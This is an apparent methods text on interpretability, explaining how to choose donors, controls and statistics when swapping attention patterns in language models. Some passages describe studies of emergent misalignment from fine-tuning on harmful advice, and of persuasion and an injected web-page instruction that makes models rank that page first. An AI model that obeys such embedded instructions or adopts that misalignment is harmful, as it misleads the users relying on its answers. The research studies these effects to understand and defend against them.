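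Replacing the residual stream at one position never produced a transfer in any of the 28 layers. Replacing it at every token of the worked examples, in layer 8, produced a transfer in 96% of cases for one pair of tasks. Results for other pairs varied enormously:

| Donor task | Recipient task | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Write in capitals | Repeat the word | 96% |
| Repeat the word | Repeat the word, with a comma between | 90% |
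| Judge the sentiment | Give the opposite | 6% |
| Write in capitals | Write in capitals, then a full stop | 0% |
| Give the word's length as a digit | Give the length as a word | 0% |

Transfer averaged only 16.7% over all 56 pairs of Cheng and Zhang's eight main tasks, and it was below 10% for 40 of the pairs. The tasks that depend on meaning, such as sentiment and opposites, showed almost no transfer to or from other tasks. But sentiment transferred in 95% to 100% of cases between versions with different labels, such as "positive" and "good". Cheng and Zhang conclude that the worked examples carry a template for the output more than an abstract task.

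The full-stop result is the most useful one for choosing a donor. Both prompts ask for the same operation, yet one extra character in the answers prevented any transfer. A cross-task swap may therefore fail because of a formatting detail unrelated to the head or the task.

Some of the successes are also less clear than they look. In a smaller test of the 96% pair, the transfer rate was 95% with the positions in order and 55% after Cheng and Zhang shuffled them, so much of the effect didn't depend on which position received which state. Transfer from writing in capitals to doubling a number was 100%, and transfer in the other direction was 0%. Numbers have no capitals, so if the test inputs were numbers, copying them could have counted as a transfer.

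When a donor's task combines two steps, transfer can also depend on which step the recipient needs. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) used donors that combine steps such as naming a country's capital and writing it in lower case. It averaged the residual stream at the last token over many such prompts and inserted the average into prompts that needed only one of the steps and had no worked examples. Across 15 combined tasks and four models, the average transfer score was 0.66, but some donors supported one step strongly and the other only weakly.

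Distant donors cause a further problem for pattern swaps, because a pattern refers to positions in a particular text. In Ouro, patterns from a steered run on the same prompt restored nearly all the correct answers. When Wu and colleagues instead used patterns from a run on an unrelated set of letter transfers, the model answered no question correctly. Both donors came from the same task, so the failure shows how closely the useful pattern depended on sentence order. A donor from another task would usually differ even more.

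### Using another version of the model as donor

A researcher can avoid differences in the text by running the same prompt through two versions of a model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) does this with versions of Tulu and OLMo from different stages of training. It swaps the attention patterns themselves, for all heads in a band of middle layers and at every position. Scores are positive if the model moves towards the donor's behaviour and negative if it moves away. The middle band scored 0.72 and 0.73 for Tulu and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo, while ten other sets of layers scored between −0.29 and +0.14.

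Answers to questions without a biasing cue stayed correct, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. With this kind of donor, every position lines up and every word has the same role. But the experiment tests what changed between two versions of a model. It can't show how one version handles two different tasks, and it doesn't isolate a single head because it swapped whole layers.

### Writing the pattern by hand

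If no donor has the right layout, the researcher can set the attention weights directly. The best-known example is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One task used sentences like those about John and Mary. The other described three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one.

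About 78% of the most important heads were the same in both tasks. The main difference was four heads that help with the names but not the colours. Three of them, the inhibition heads, make later heads attend less to the repeated name. The fourth, a negative mover head, lowers the score of whatever word it attends to. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

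Merullo and colleagues changed the attention of these four heads at the last token, giving each of the two wrong colours a weight of 0.5. They left the value vectors unchanged.

| Heads with a new pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new mistakes, and it affected later heads as the researchers had predicted from the other task. The heads that copy the answer attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. These effects are better evidence for a shared mechanism than the accuracy alone. The researchers had to know which colours were wrong to set the weights, and lowering the scores of two known wrong answers would be expected to improve accuracy anyway.

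The experiment did not swap patterns between tasks, since none of the patterns came from a sentence about names. In those sentences, the negative mover head attends to the second mention of the repeated name, and the same position in a colour prompt would hold an unrelated word. On colour prompts, the head normally puts most of its weight on the first token and less than 5% on the colours. The experiment therefore shows what these heads can do when they attend to the wrong answers, not what they usually do on this task.

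Zou and colleagues also wrote patterns by hand, directing all of a head's attention to one position. They repeated the test with digits, letters and number words as position labels, both in order and shuffled. Shuffling the labels prevented the model from relying on a memorised link between a label and its usual place. Hand-written patterns make such variations easy, but the head may never produce them on real input, whereas a matched donor supplies a pattern that the head has produced once.

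### Averaging over many donors

Averaging removes the quirks of individual donors, but it can also remove what the researcher wants to test. On the six-token version of the prompt, our head gives the three colours weights of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.30 for every "LAST" list, so the average over 200 such lists is the same and should still produce "green".

Suppose a researcher averages the patterns from equal numbers of "FIRST", "MIDDLE" and "LAST" lists. Each colour gets (0.30 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.113, so the head would favour no colour, even though each donor's pattern strongly favoured one. A failed swap with this average would not show whether the head selects items.

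Averaging affects queries differently from patterns. Sen Sharma and colleagues averaged the query over versions of a donor prompt with the right item in different places. This removed information about the item's position but kept its category, which was the same in every version, and slightly improved their results. Averaging the patterns from those prompts would have spread the attention weight over all the item's positions.

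Average patterns best suit heads that always attend to the same relative position, such as the previous token. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* estimates fixed patterns from many calibration inputs and assigns them to selected heads partway through training. The rest of the model can then adapt to them, so success there doesn't mean an average pattern would work in a model that has already been trained.

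### What researchers have swapped so far

Much of the evidence about donors comes from activations other than attention patterns:

| Source | What changed | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Patterns of one, four or sixteen heads | Another graph or letter route, or the same input steered differently |
| *Many Biases, One Circuit* | Patterns of whole layers | Same prompt, another version of the model |
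| Variengien and Winsor | Patterns of all heads over a story; separately, the residual stream | Same story with another question; for the residual stream, also other stories |
| Merullo and colleagues | Patterns of four heads | None, set by hand |
| Zou and colleagues | Patterns of one or two heads | None, set by hand |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Queries | Other lists, layouts, languages and tasks |
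| Darade and Thorat | Keys and values at one token | Same task, one variable changed |
| Zhang and Nanda | Outputs of heads and MLPs | Same sentence before a word change or noise |
| Guo, Du and Chen | Outputs of attention layers and MLPs | Near, random and cross-task prompts |
| Cheng and Zhang | Residual stream at many tokens | Average over another task |
| *Internal Chain-of-Thought* | Residual stream at the last token | Average over a combined task |

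None of these experiments copies a single head's pattern from one language task to another, and published examples of that test seem to be very rare. The single-head swap by Wu and colleagues used two graphs but the same task. Sun and colleagues swapped one head's pattern between versions of the same question, and the swap in the TransformerLens tutorial is between versions of the same sentence. Advice on taking a single head's pattern from a different task therefore rests mostly on analogy with other kinds of swap.

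### A procedure for selecting donors

A researcher can fix the following steps before running any swap:

1. Name the variable under test and write donors that change only that variable. Add more distant donors later, as a test of how far the result extends.
2. Match the length and the role of each token. "LONGEST" may take more tokens than "FIRST", which would shift every colour.
3. Compare the weight on the first token. If the head gives it between 0.5 and 0.7 on ordinary recipients, set that range in advance and leave out donors that fall outside it.
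4. Keep only pairs in which the model answers the donor, the recipient and the natural reference prompt correctly, and in which the competing explanations predict different answers. (Donors with the same answer are useful as controls.)
5. Draw donors at random from those that remain.
6. Use many donors for each recipient, and report how the results vary between them.

The fourth step filters donors by the model's behaviour before the swap. This is legitimate, but it narrows the claim to inputs that the model handles well. The results should state how many pairs the filter removes. Wu and colleagues filtered the pairs this way for their small graph models but kept every pair for Ouro, so the two success rates don't measure quite the same thing.

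Selecting donors by their effect can make a head seem involved in a task when it isn't. Suppose a head plays no part in the task, but each donor has a 5% chance of producing the predicted answer by accident. A researcher who tries 20 independent donors has a 64% chance of finding at least one that produces it. Random selection avoids this problem. Darade and Thorat used a random number generator with a fixed seed to choose one donor of each kind for every recipient, so all three kinds were tested on the same recipients. If the researcher needs to try several prompt templates first, the final test should use new pairs.

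The sixth step matters because very different results can have the same average. If ten donors succeed in 70% of cases overall, each may succeed 70% of the time, or seven may always succeed and three never. The second result suggests that something about the donors, such as the position of one word, decides the outcome. Guo, Du and Chen found this kind of variation between relations. Their first MLP scored about 0.18 overall, but it scored 0.93 for one relation and 0.10 or less for half of the 22 relations they examined.

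Recipients need to vary too. Variengien and Winsor found heads that attend to city names but each contribute directly to the answer for only one city. One such head responded to "Valencia", so a test with a single recipient would make it look like a general part of the mechanism if the recipient was about Valencia, and would make it seem to do nothing if the recipient was about any other city.

A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in the overall success rate by resampling the pairs many times and recalculating the rate each time. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* does this 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It uses each prompt in a pair once as donor and once as recipient, and keeps the two swaps together when resampling because they aren't independent. Swaps that share a donor aren't independent either. If 1,000 swaps use only ten donors, the researcher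 should resample the donors as well, or the result will look far more certain than it is.

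## Controls for a pattern swap

Even a matched donor supplies a pattern that the recipient's own run didn't produce, so the predicted answer may still appear for a reason other than rerouting. A control repeats the experiment with one change, chosen so that the result should differ depending on whether rerouting or a rival explanation is correct. In the table, the recipient is "FIRST: red, blue, green =", the main donor is "LAST: pink, grey, gold =", and the researcher predicts "green".

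| Control | Example | Rival explanation it excludes | Result if rerouting is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient as its own donor | "FIRST: red, blue, green =" | The code alters something besides the pattern | No change at all |
| Another input from the recipient's task | "FIRST: pink, grey, gold =" | Any pattern from another prompt changes the answer | red |
| Donor with the recipient's answer | "LAST: blue, green, red =" | The swap brings in the donor's answer | green |
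| Donor's weights shuffled across positions | The weight on the third item moves elsewhere | Taking attention away from "red" is enough | "green" becomes rare |
| Same swap in random heads of the layer | Main donor, other heads | Any head in this layer would do | red |
| Donor's values with the recipient's pattern | "LAST: red, blue, green =" | The instruction changes what the head copies, not where it reads | red |
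| Head whose role is already known | A head known to copy names | The method can't detect rerouting | The answer predicted for that head |
| Reverse direction | Recipient "LAST: pink, grey, gold =", donor "FIRST: red, blue, green =" | Any disturbance favours the last item | pink |

The known head matters most when the main swap fails. The other controls matter most when it succeeds.

### The recipient as its own donor

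Putting the recipient's own pattern back should change nothing beyond rounding error, but this check misses some programming errors. If the code overwrites the wrong head or row, it puts back that head's or row's own weights, so nothing changes. The researcher should therefore also read out the pattern after a real swap and confirm that the intended row matches the donor's. *RouteVerify* (2026) adds that passing the check validates the code but isn't evidence that the component has no effect.

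Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran this check on output swaps between models, and it works the same way for patterns. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Such narrow training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They then copied the outputs of three heads from one model to another and measured how strongly the receiving model preferred a harmful answer to a harmless one. When a model was its own donor, its score stayed the same to three decimal places. When the donor was one of the other two models, its heads reproduced on average 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads.

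### Donors with the same task or the same answer

The control donor "FIRST: pink, grey, gold =" is a prompt for the first item, like the recipient, so swapping in its pattern should leave the answer at "red". If this swap produces "green" almost as often as the swap from the main donor does, the instruction isn't responsible for the change.

The donor prompt "LAST: blue, green, red =" selects a different list position from the recipient prompt but has the same answer, "red". A pattern swap should still produce "green", which is the answer to neither prompt. If the head supplies the answer, an output swap should leave the answer as "red", so this pair also reveals code that mistakenly swaps the whole output instead of only the pattern.

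Alternatively, the researcher can keep the main donor's answer and change the instruction, as in "FIRST: gold, grey, pink =". Swapping in this donor's pattern should leave the answer "red" unchanged. If it doesn't, the head may be responding to the word "gold" wherever it appears.

### Quirke's transfer tests

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied controls of this kind to output swaps in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts were short questions, 25 in each of five families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, the order of dates, and adding or subtracting clock times.

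Quirke asked four questions about each head or group of heads:

1. Is it necessary? Quirke set its output to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell, compared with the damage to other families.
2. Is the task decodable? A simple classifier tried to identify the task from the head's output.
3. Can its own output repair the damage? Quirke put the original output back, either at the prompt's positions or at the answer's.
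4. Does its output transfer? Quirke copied it from a prompt that asked for one computation into a matched prompt that asked for another.

One head in Qwen's first layer seemed especially important for prompts about clock times. Removing this head and four others lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on those prompts, which divided its probability by about 6.5. The drop was at most 0.486 on any other family of prompts. Restoring this head's output across the prompt reversed 82% of the effect of removing it.

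Quirke then copied this head's output from a prompt about adding time into one about subtracting it. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209. This doesn't show that the swap transferred addition, because the rise was 1.338 when the donor prompt required the same computation as the recipient. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers also rose, including those of impossible answers. Quirke concludes that the swap carried over general information about the donor prompt, not the operation.

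Other heads failed in other ways:

| Heads | Damage repaired by restoring the prompt | Change in donor's answer after transfer | Same-computation control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times: leading head | 82% | +1.209 | +1.338 |
| Qwen, times: five heads | 72% | +1.328 | +1.600 |
| Llama, number properties: one head | 100% | +0.001 | – |
| Llama, comparisons: one head | 104% | −0.015 | – |
| Mistral, dates: leading head | 102% | +0.001 | – |

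The same-answer control mattered in Mistral's comparison task. Copying the outputs of five heads from a donor with the opposite request lowered the share of prompts on which the right answer ranked first from 73.0% to 64.5%. With donors that had the same answer but asked for a different computation, the share fell more, from 72.5% to 60.0%. Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads whose restored outputs repaired most of the damage at the prompt's positions, and none of them transferred a computation cleanly.

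The classifier identified the task family with 76% to 93% accuracy from the selected heads, but random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well. Reading the task from a head's output was therefore weak evidence that the head had a special role.

Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task family received the full set of transfer controls, and most of the results for heads are averages without confidence intervals. The study also does not show whether the heads' patterns would have transferred. A pattern swap would leave out the donor's values, but a pattern can also reflect the layout or wording of the donor prompt, so the swap needs the same controls.

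### What positive controls can show

A failed transfer is informative only if the method could have detected a real one. Quirke tested this in Qwen with a function vector, an average internal state taken from worked examples of a task. Adding the vector to a prompt that left the task open raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, success was zero both with and without the vector. The method could supply a missing instruction, but this test gave no evidence that it could override one.

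To test overriding, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract single digits, using three random starting points. All three models learned the task, but only one stored the requested operation in a compact state that Quirke could move between prompts. Moving that state raised the rate of answers for the other operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. This experiment acted on the residual stream of a tiny model, so it doesn't show that the method would detect an instruction carried by a head in a large one. Quirke therefore doesn't rule out that the tested heads carry such an instruction.

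Another experiment, on two-step arithmetic in Qwen, has the same weakness. Quirke added a residual-stream direction that distinguished plus from minus, but in 32 trials each way the model never gave the other operation's answer. The true rate of such answers is therefore probably below 11%, but no positive control showed that any intervention at that layer could change the operation.

For the colour lists, the positive control should also swap one head's pattern, and the swap should have to override an explicit instruction. The small graph models of Wu and colleagues are one candidate, since swapping one head's pattern usually rerouted the answer. A researcher could also train a small transformer on "FIRST" and "LAST" lists and find its selecting head without using pattern swaps. Success in a small model would validate the code and the scoring, but it would be weaker evidence about a large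 model, where other heads may compensate for the swap.

### Shuffling the donor's weights

A donor's pattern may change the answer only because it takes attention away from "red". Shuffling the donor's weights across positions tests this.

The researcher leaves the first token's weight in place and shuffles the others. The entropy stays the same because it depends on the sizes of the weights, not their order. On the six-token prompt "FIRST red blue green =", the matched donor's row and one shuffled version are:

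| Row | start | task | red | blue | green | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Shuffled | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

One in five random shuffles would leave the 0.30 weight on "green" and reproduce the effect under test, so the researcher should exclude those. If the 0.30 lands on the task word or the "=" sign, whose value vectors we earlier assumed to be zero, the head writes almost nothing. Moving the weight only between colours avoids this and lets the researcher also test whether the shuffled row in the table produces "blue", as it should.

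No published study seems to have compared a pattern swap with a shuffled version of the same donor's weights. He and Wu came close, using random rows that differed from the originals as much as the real replacements did. *RouteVerify* uses a similar control for other activations, adding random noise as large as the difference between donor and recipient. It notes that even if noise has a weaker effect, a structured replacement unrelated to the right answer could still have the same effect as the donor. A shuffled pattern has the same limitation, so it should supplement a real pattern from another "FIRST" list.

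#### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests 200 pairs of colour lists and counts how often "green" scores higher than "red". These figures are invented:

| Pattern in the head | "green" above "red" | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's, no swap | 6% | – |
| Recipient's, put back | 6% | 0 |
| From another "FIRST" list | 8% | +2 |
| From the "LAST" donor | 46% | +40 |
| From the "LAST" donor, shuffled | 41% | +35 |
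| "LAST" donor, but in random heads of the layer | 9% | +3 |

The raw effect is 40 points, and the effects of using another "FIRST" list or random heads are much smaller. But shuffled weights have an effect of 35 points, so only 5 points can be attributed to the position the donor attended to. The head evidently supports "red" on these lists, because the model favors "red" less whenever the head attends to something else. But this is poor evidence that the head's pattern selects the third item.

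Even the 5-point difference is uncertain. Suppose "green" overtook "red" with the donor's pattern but not with the shuffled one in 30 pairs, and the reverse happened in 20. The difference is 10 pairs out of 200, or 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +12 points.

Subtraction also assumes that the effects of the disturbance and the rerouting add up. If the shuffled pattern alone made "green" overtake "red" in 95% of cases, rerouting could raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points. Recording the model's top answer from the whole vocabulary helps, because a swap that only weakens "red" should often produce "blue" or an unrelated word.

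### Different words and random heads

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Melissa Wessel tested whether heads carry an abstract rule or information about particular words. The prompts contain groups of three words that follow a rule, such as "the third word repeats the first", and the model has to complete the last group. Models often fail when the prompt has only one example. Wessel copied the outputs of selected heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one.

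Wessel used two controls. One took the donor's outputs from a prompt with the same rule but entirely different words. The other copied the outputs of random heads from outside the circuit, the set of heads that earlier tests had linked to the task. For the rule above, accuracy was:

| Outputs copied | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| All selected heads | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
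| Random heads | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |
| Rule heads only | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Rule heads only, donor with different words | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |

In Llama, the rule heads worked equally well with different words, so their outputs seem to carry the rule itself. With different words, 69% of the improvement remained in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, so part of what these heads carry depends on the words. Without the control, the results for Llama and Qwen would have looked nearly identical.

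For a pattern swap, the equivalent donor is another "LAST" list with different colours. If the head selects by position, the results should hardly change. Wessel's donors are much longer than the recipients, so they would need adjusting for a pattern swap.

Swapping the random heads' patterns changed accuracy by between −7.5 and +7.0 points, so a researcher can't assume that this control has no effect. Wessel used as many random heads as selected heads but didn't match their layers. A head in the last layer can't influence any later head, so it may be an unfairly weak control for a head in the middle of the model.

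Haseeb and Tahir matched the layers too. For each fine-tuned model, they replaced the outputs of five selected heads with those of the original model, then did the same with ten random sets containing equally many heads from each layer. The table gives the share of harmful answers:

| Heads replaced | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
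| Five random heads, average of ten sets | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

In the medical model, making the replacements in random heads produced about a third of the reduction in the share of harmful answers. In the other two models, it slightly increased that share, so disturbance can't explain the reduction there.

Heads in the same layer can still differ greatly in how much they write. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), removing 24 selected heads from Mistral-7B shifted the logit difference by 0.45. Removing 24 random heads shifted it by only 0.01, but removing random heads with output matrices of similar size shifted it by 0.31. In Gemma-2-2B, the selected heads had more than six times the effect of heads matched for size. *ObserverBench* (2026) chose controls from the same layer and key-value group, and matched them by output size and attention. It didn't select them by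 their causal effects, which would have biased the comparison.

For pattern swaps, a random head also needs a pattern that differs between the donor and the recipient. If it attends almost entirely to the first token in both runs, swapping its pattern changes almost nothing, and the selected head looks special by comparison. We can avoid this by choosing random heads whose patterns change about as much as the selected head's.

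A random control may also include an important component. *Many Biases, One Circuit* swapped the patterns of whole layers between versions of a model. The researchers had decided in advance that the chosen layers must have more than twice the effect of the strongest control. In Tulu, the chosen layers failed this test because some of the random sets included layer 17, which contains a head that strongly influences the answer. Those sets reproduced 63% to 74% of the difference between versions, about as much as the chosen layers did. The researchers then ran 20 new random sets in each family of models, leaving out the layers known to matter, and all of them stayed below 30%. The new controls show that most layers don't have this effect, but the researchers excluded layer 17 only after seeing the first results.

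### Swapping only the values, or reversing the direction

Wu and colleagues swapped values as well as patterns in their test of the learned map for Ouro. Installing the patterns from the run with the map restored nearly all of the correct answers. Installing only the values from that run gave no correct answers, and neither did swapping the patterns of comparison heads.

A value swap is informative only if the relevant values differ between the two inputs. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, the model kept its original answer in 95.4% of cases when the heads that match a named shape to a panel read the donor's image values. The researchers explain that these values carry the panel's location, which was the same in both images. Sixteen other heads pass the location on to the position where the model answers. Swapping only the values in these heads produced the predicted answer in 87.5% of cases.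 If such a head always reads from the same word, a pattern swap would not reveal its role, even though the model depends on it.

Reversing the direction of the swap guards against a bias towards one answer. If disturbing the head always favours the last item, "LAST" patterns will seem to work on "FIRST" lists, but "FIRST" patterns won't produce the first item on "LAST" lists. The two directions needn't work equally well. In one of Wu and colleagues' graph models, two-step patterns produced the two-step answer in 45% of cases, and one-step patterns produced the one-step answer in 61%.

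### Choosing and testing heads on separate prompts

Searching many heads for the largest effect exaggerates that effect. Suppose none of 200 heads has any real effect, but chance makes their measured effects vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest measured effect will typically be about 14 points, although the same head should average zero on new prompts.

Some papers select heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* ranks heads on 200 pairs of prompts, chooses the number of heads on another 100, and reports results on 500 more. *ObserverBench* uses attention to narrow 784 heads to 32, removes each of the 32 in turn on a separate set of prompts to select eight, and tests those eight on 256 new prompts. A researcher with too few prompts for a large test set can repeat the split between selection and test prompts many times. *Persistent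 Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) does this 200 times for residual-stream patches.

#### Correcting for many heads

If the researcher reports every head that passes a threshold, the threshold has to account for the number of heads tested. Gemma 2-2B has 208 heads, so at the usual 5% level about ten would pass by chance even if none had an effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 208 = 0.00024 here. *Many Biases, One Circuit* applies it to 13 comparisons between stages of training. One increase had a p-value of 0.048, which would pass as a single test but is above the corrected level of 0.0038.

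Wessel used a permutation test that takes account of how the heads' results vary together:

1. Reverse the sign of each prompt pair's effect at random.
2. Recalculate every head's average and record the largest.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Accept only heads whose real average exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

This works because a head with no effect should be as likely to raise the score as to lower it. An unfamiliar pattern can break that assumption by consistently weakening "red". For a pattern swap, the researcher should therefore test the difference between the effects of the donor's pattern and its shuffled version, not the raw effect. If the researcher chose a single head using other prompts, the test needs no correction for the heads searched earlier.

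#### Resampling by question

Repeated runs on one question aren't independent. Haseeb and Tahir generated 144 answers per condition from only nine prompts, with 16 answers each. To calculate confidence intervals, they resampled whole prompts 10,000 times, keeping each prompt's answers together. In the medical model, the selected heads reduced harmful answers by 10.6 points more than random heads did, with an interval from 1.7 to 20.2. The interval of −2 to +12 in the worked example assumes that the 200 pairs are unrelated, and would probably be wider if the pairs shared lists.

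Resampling can't correct a bias that every sample shares. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, disturbed early or late layers and compared the damage on maths solutions and Wikipedia articles. In five models, the results suggested that early layers matter more for maths. In the three models they analysed in detail, the whole effect came from predicting blank spaces, which are more common in the maths texts. Leaving those out reversed the effect. A pooled result on colour lists could likewise come from a few colours or from one position in the list, so researchers should also report the effect for each colour and position separately.

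## How much of the effect one head explains

Once a pattern swap has passed its controls, how large its effect seems depends on what we compare it with. Comparing it with the effect of swapping the same head's output shows how much of the head's influence comes from where it attends. Comparing it with the full difference between the donor and recipient runs shows how much of the model's change in behaviour passes through that head's pattern. In one model below, a head's attention pattern accounts for most of that head's influence but less than a third of the change in the answer.

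### One head's role in persuasion

Sun and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, in a study of how persuasive text changes a model's answers. They gave four models factual questions with four options. In the persuasive version of each prompt, a passage before the options argued for one wrong answer by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. The clean version replaced that passage with the sentence "I don't have a preferred answer here" and was otherwise identical. Llama-3 8B switched from the right answer to the promoted one in 42.5% of 2,718 attempts.

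In a second task, the models chose the best of four web pages for a search query. In the altered version, one page ended with an instruction to rank it above the others.

To find the heads responsible, Sun and colleagues copied each head's output from the clean run into the persuasive run and measured the rise in the probability of the correct option. In Llama-3, head 24 of layer 17 (L17H24) raised it by 47.28 percentage points, while the next best head raised it by 12.00. Swapping only L17H24's attention pattern raised it by 42.10 points, 89% of the rise from copying the head's full output.

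This head attends mainly to the line break after each option, not to the option's letter. The line breaks look identical in the text, but by layer 17 the model's internal state at each one encodes which option it follows. The head copies that information to the answer position, so persuasion can change the answer just by changing which line break the head attends to.

The table gives results for all the heads Sun and colleagues selected, which they call decision heads. For web pages, it shows the rise in the probability of the page the model chose without the added instruction. The output swaps come from a second run, so the figure for Llama-3 differs slightly from the one above.

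| Task | Model and head | Pairs | Pattern swap, points (95% interval) | Output swap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Llama-3 8B, L17H24 | 277 | 42.10 (36.60 to 47.75) | 47.41 |
| Questions | Gemma-3 12B, L29H11 | 142 | 56.87 (43.12 to 70.88) | 65.91 |
| Questions | OLMo-2 7B, L18H19 | 483 | 27.05 (23.54 to 30.69) | 36.41 |
| Questions | Qwen-3 4B, L24H29 | 373 | 19.93 (13.70 to 27.12) | 28.00 |
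| Questions | Qwen-3 4B, L24H31 | 373 | 28.16 (21.37 to 35.38) | 36.01 |
| Web pages | Llama-3 8B, L17H24 | 528 | 31.91 (30.50 to 33.24) | 32.12 |
| Web pages | Gemma-3 12B, L29H11 | 300 | 22.91 (19.44 to 26.36) | 27.48 |
| Web pages | OLMo-2 7B, L18H19 | 231 | 21.31 (19.90 to 22.80) | 21.07 |
| Web pages | Qwen-3 4B, L24H29 | 305 | 13.43 (10.79 to 16.26) | 13.85 |
| Web pages | Qwen-3 4B, L24H31 | 305 | 10.48 (8.26 to 12.94) | 10.27 |

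On the factual questions, the pattern swaps had 71% to 89% of the effect of the output swaps. On the web pages, the two kinds of swap had almost the same effect in every model except Gemma-3.

The effects, which range from 10.48 to 56.87 points, don't rank the heads by strength, because the same increase in a logit changes a probability by different amounts depending on where the probability starts. On the factual questions, the pattern swap in Qwen's L24H31 raised the correct option's logit by 6.92, compared with 2.93 for Llama's L17H24, but it had a smaller effect on the probability. This is probably because persuasion had left the correct option's logit much further below the leading option's in Qwen than in Llama.

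#### The share of the whole change

In a follow-up experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the promoted answer's name in the persuasive passages with a description, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. The passages became less effective but still changed many answers. In these cases, the pattern of L17H24 in Llama-3 accounted for 62% of the drop in the correct option's probability between the clean and persuasive runs. The figure was 66% for Gemma's head, with a wide interval of 49% to 86%, and 45% for OLMo's. Each of Qwen's two heads accounted for less than 30%.

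They also ran this pattern swap on every head in each model (768 to 1,152 heads per model). The heads in the table ranked first again, with Qwen's two ranking first and second.

### What the persuasion figures cover

All of these percentages come from cases where persuasion succeeded. Sun and colleagues kept a pair only if the passage changed the model's answer to the one it promoted and the model preferred its chosen option by at least 10 percentage points in both runs. For Llama-3, this left 277 of 1,179 candidate pairs, drawn from 64 questions. This is a reasonable way to study how successful persuasion works, but we can learn little from it about the cases in which the model resisted.

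Another of their experiments also includes those cases. They trained a small correction to the keys that L17H24 uses, then tested it on new questions with all nine persuasive passages for each, whether or not the passage had worked before. Llama-3's accuracy under persuasion rose from 53.7% to 75.1%, compared with 54.2% after the same training on a random head in the same layer. The experiment changed keys rather than swapping patterns, but it suggests that the head matters beyond the selected pairs.

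Sun and colleagues also ranked the heads on the same pairs that they later used for the pattern swaps, which tends to inflate the top head's effect. The inflation is probably small on the factual questions, where the top head in Llama-3 had about four times the effect of the runner-up. On the web pages, swapping the output of Gemma's L28H6 had a larger effect than swapping that of L29H11 (32.60 points against 27.57), but the pattern-swap results don't include L28H6.

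The swaps replaced only part of each attention pattern, because a persuasive prompt is longer than its clean partner and the two line up only where they share text. For the factual questions, the swaps replaced attention to the list of options, and for the web pages, attention to the documents and the list. The main results therefore don't test the head's attention to the persuasive passage. Replacing part of a row can also change how much attention that part receives in total. The follow-up experiment avoided this by keeping the list's total attention the same as in the persuasive run and changing only how it was divided among the options.

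A more serious gap is that neither the pattern-swap results nor the appendices include a comparison donor, such as an unrelated question or a pattern with shuffled weights. The clean pattern might therefore have helped partly by drawing attention away from the promoted option, whether or not it directed attention to the right one. A clean prompt for a different question, with D as its right answer, could separate these explanations. If the pattern works by directing attention to the right option, swapping it in should make the model choose D, even when D is neither the right answer nor the promoted option in the recipient.

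Sun and colleagues came close to this test when they edited the decision heads' keys so that the heads would favour each of the four options in turn. On held-out questions, the model chose the favoured option in 56% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and task. An edit with no effect would give 25%. They ran two controls:

- The value-only control changed what the heads would copy from the favoured option and left the attention weights alone.
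- The random-direction control edited the keys along a direction unrelated to the one they had found.

Both controls left the rate at about 25% and changed the favoured option's probability by less than 0.3 points on average. This is strong evidence that directing these heads to an option makes the model choose it. But the controls apply to the key edit, so they can't show what a pattern from another donor would have done.

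### Replaying and freezing the patterns

If persuasion works through the decision heads' patterns, something earlier in the model must change those patterns. Sun and colleagues looked for it by copying an earlier attention layer's output between runs on persuasive prompts and runs on anonymised ones, in which a phrase such as "a person" replaces the promoted answer's name. They then tested whether the resulting change in the answer passed through the decision heads. In a replay test, they installed only the heads' changed patterns in a fresh run. In a freezing test, they repeated the copy but held those patterns at their original weights.

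They ran both tests in both directions, from the persuasive run to the anonymised one and back. Replaying the patterns reproduced much of the earlier layer's effect, and freezing them removed much of it. They report the results as curves over the layers and give no overall percentage. Some of the effect remained under freezing, so part of it must reach the answer by other routes.

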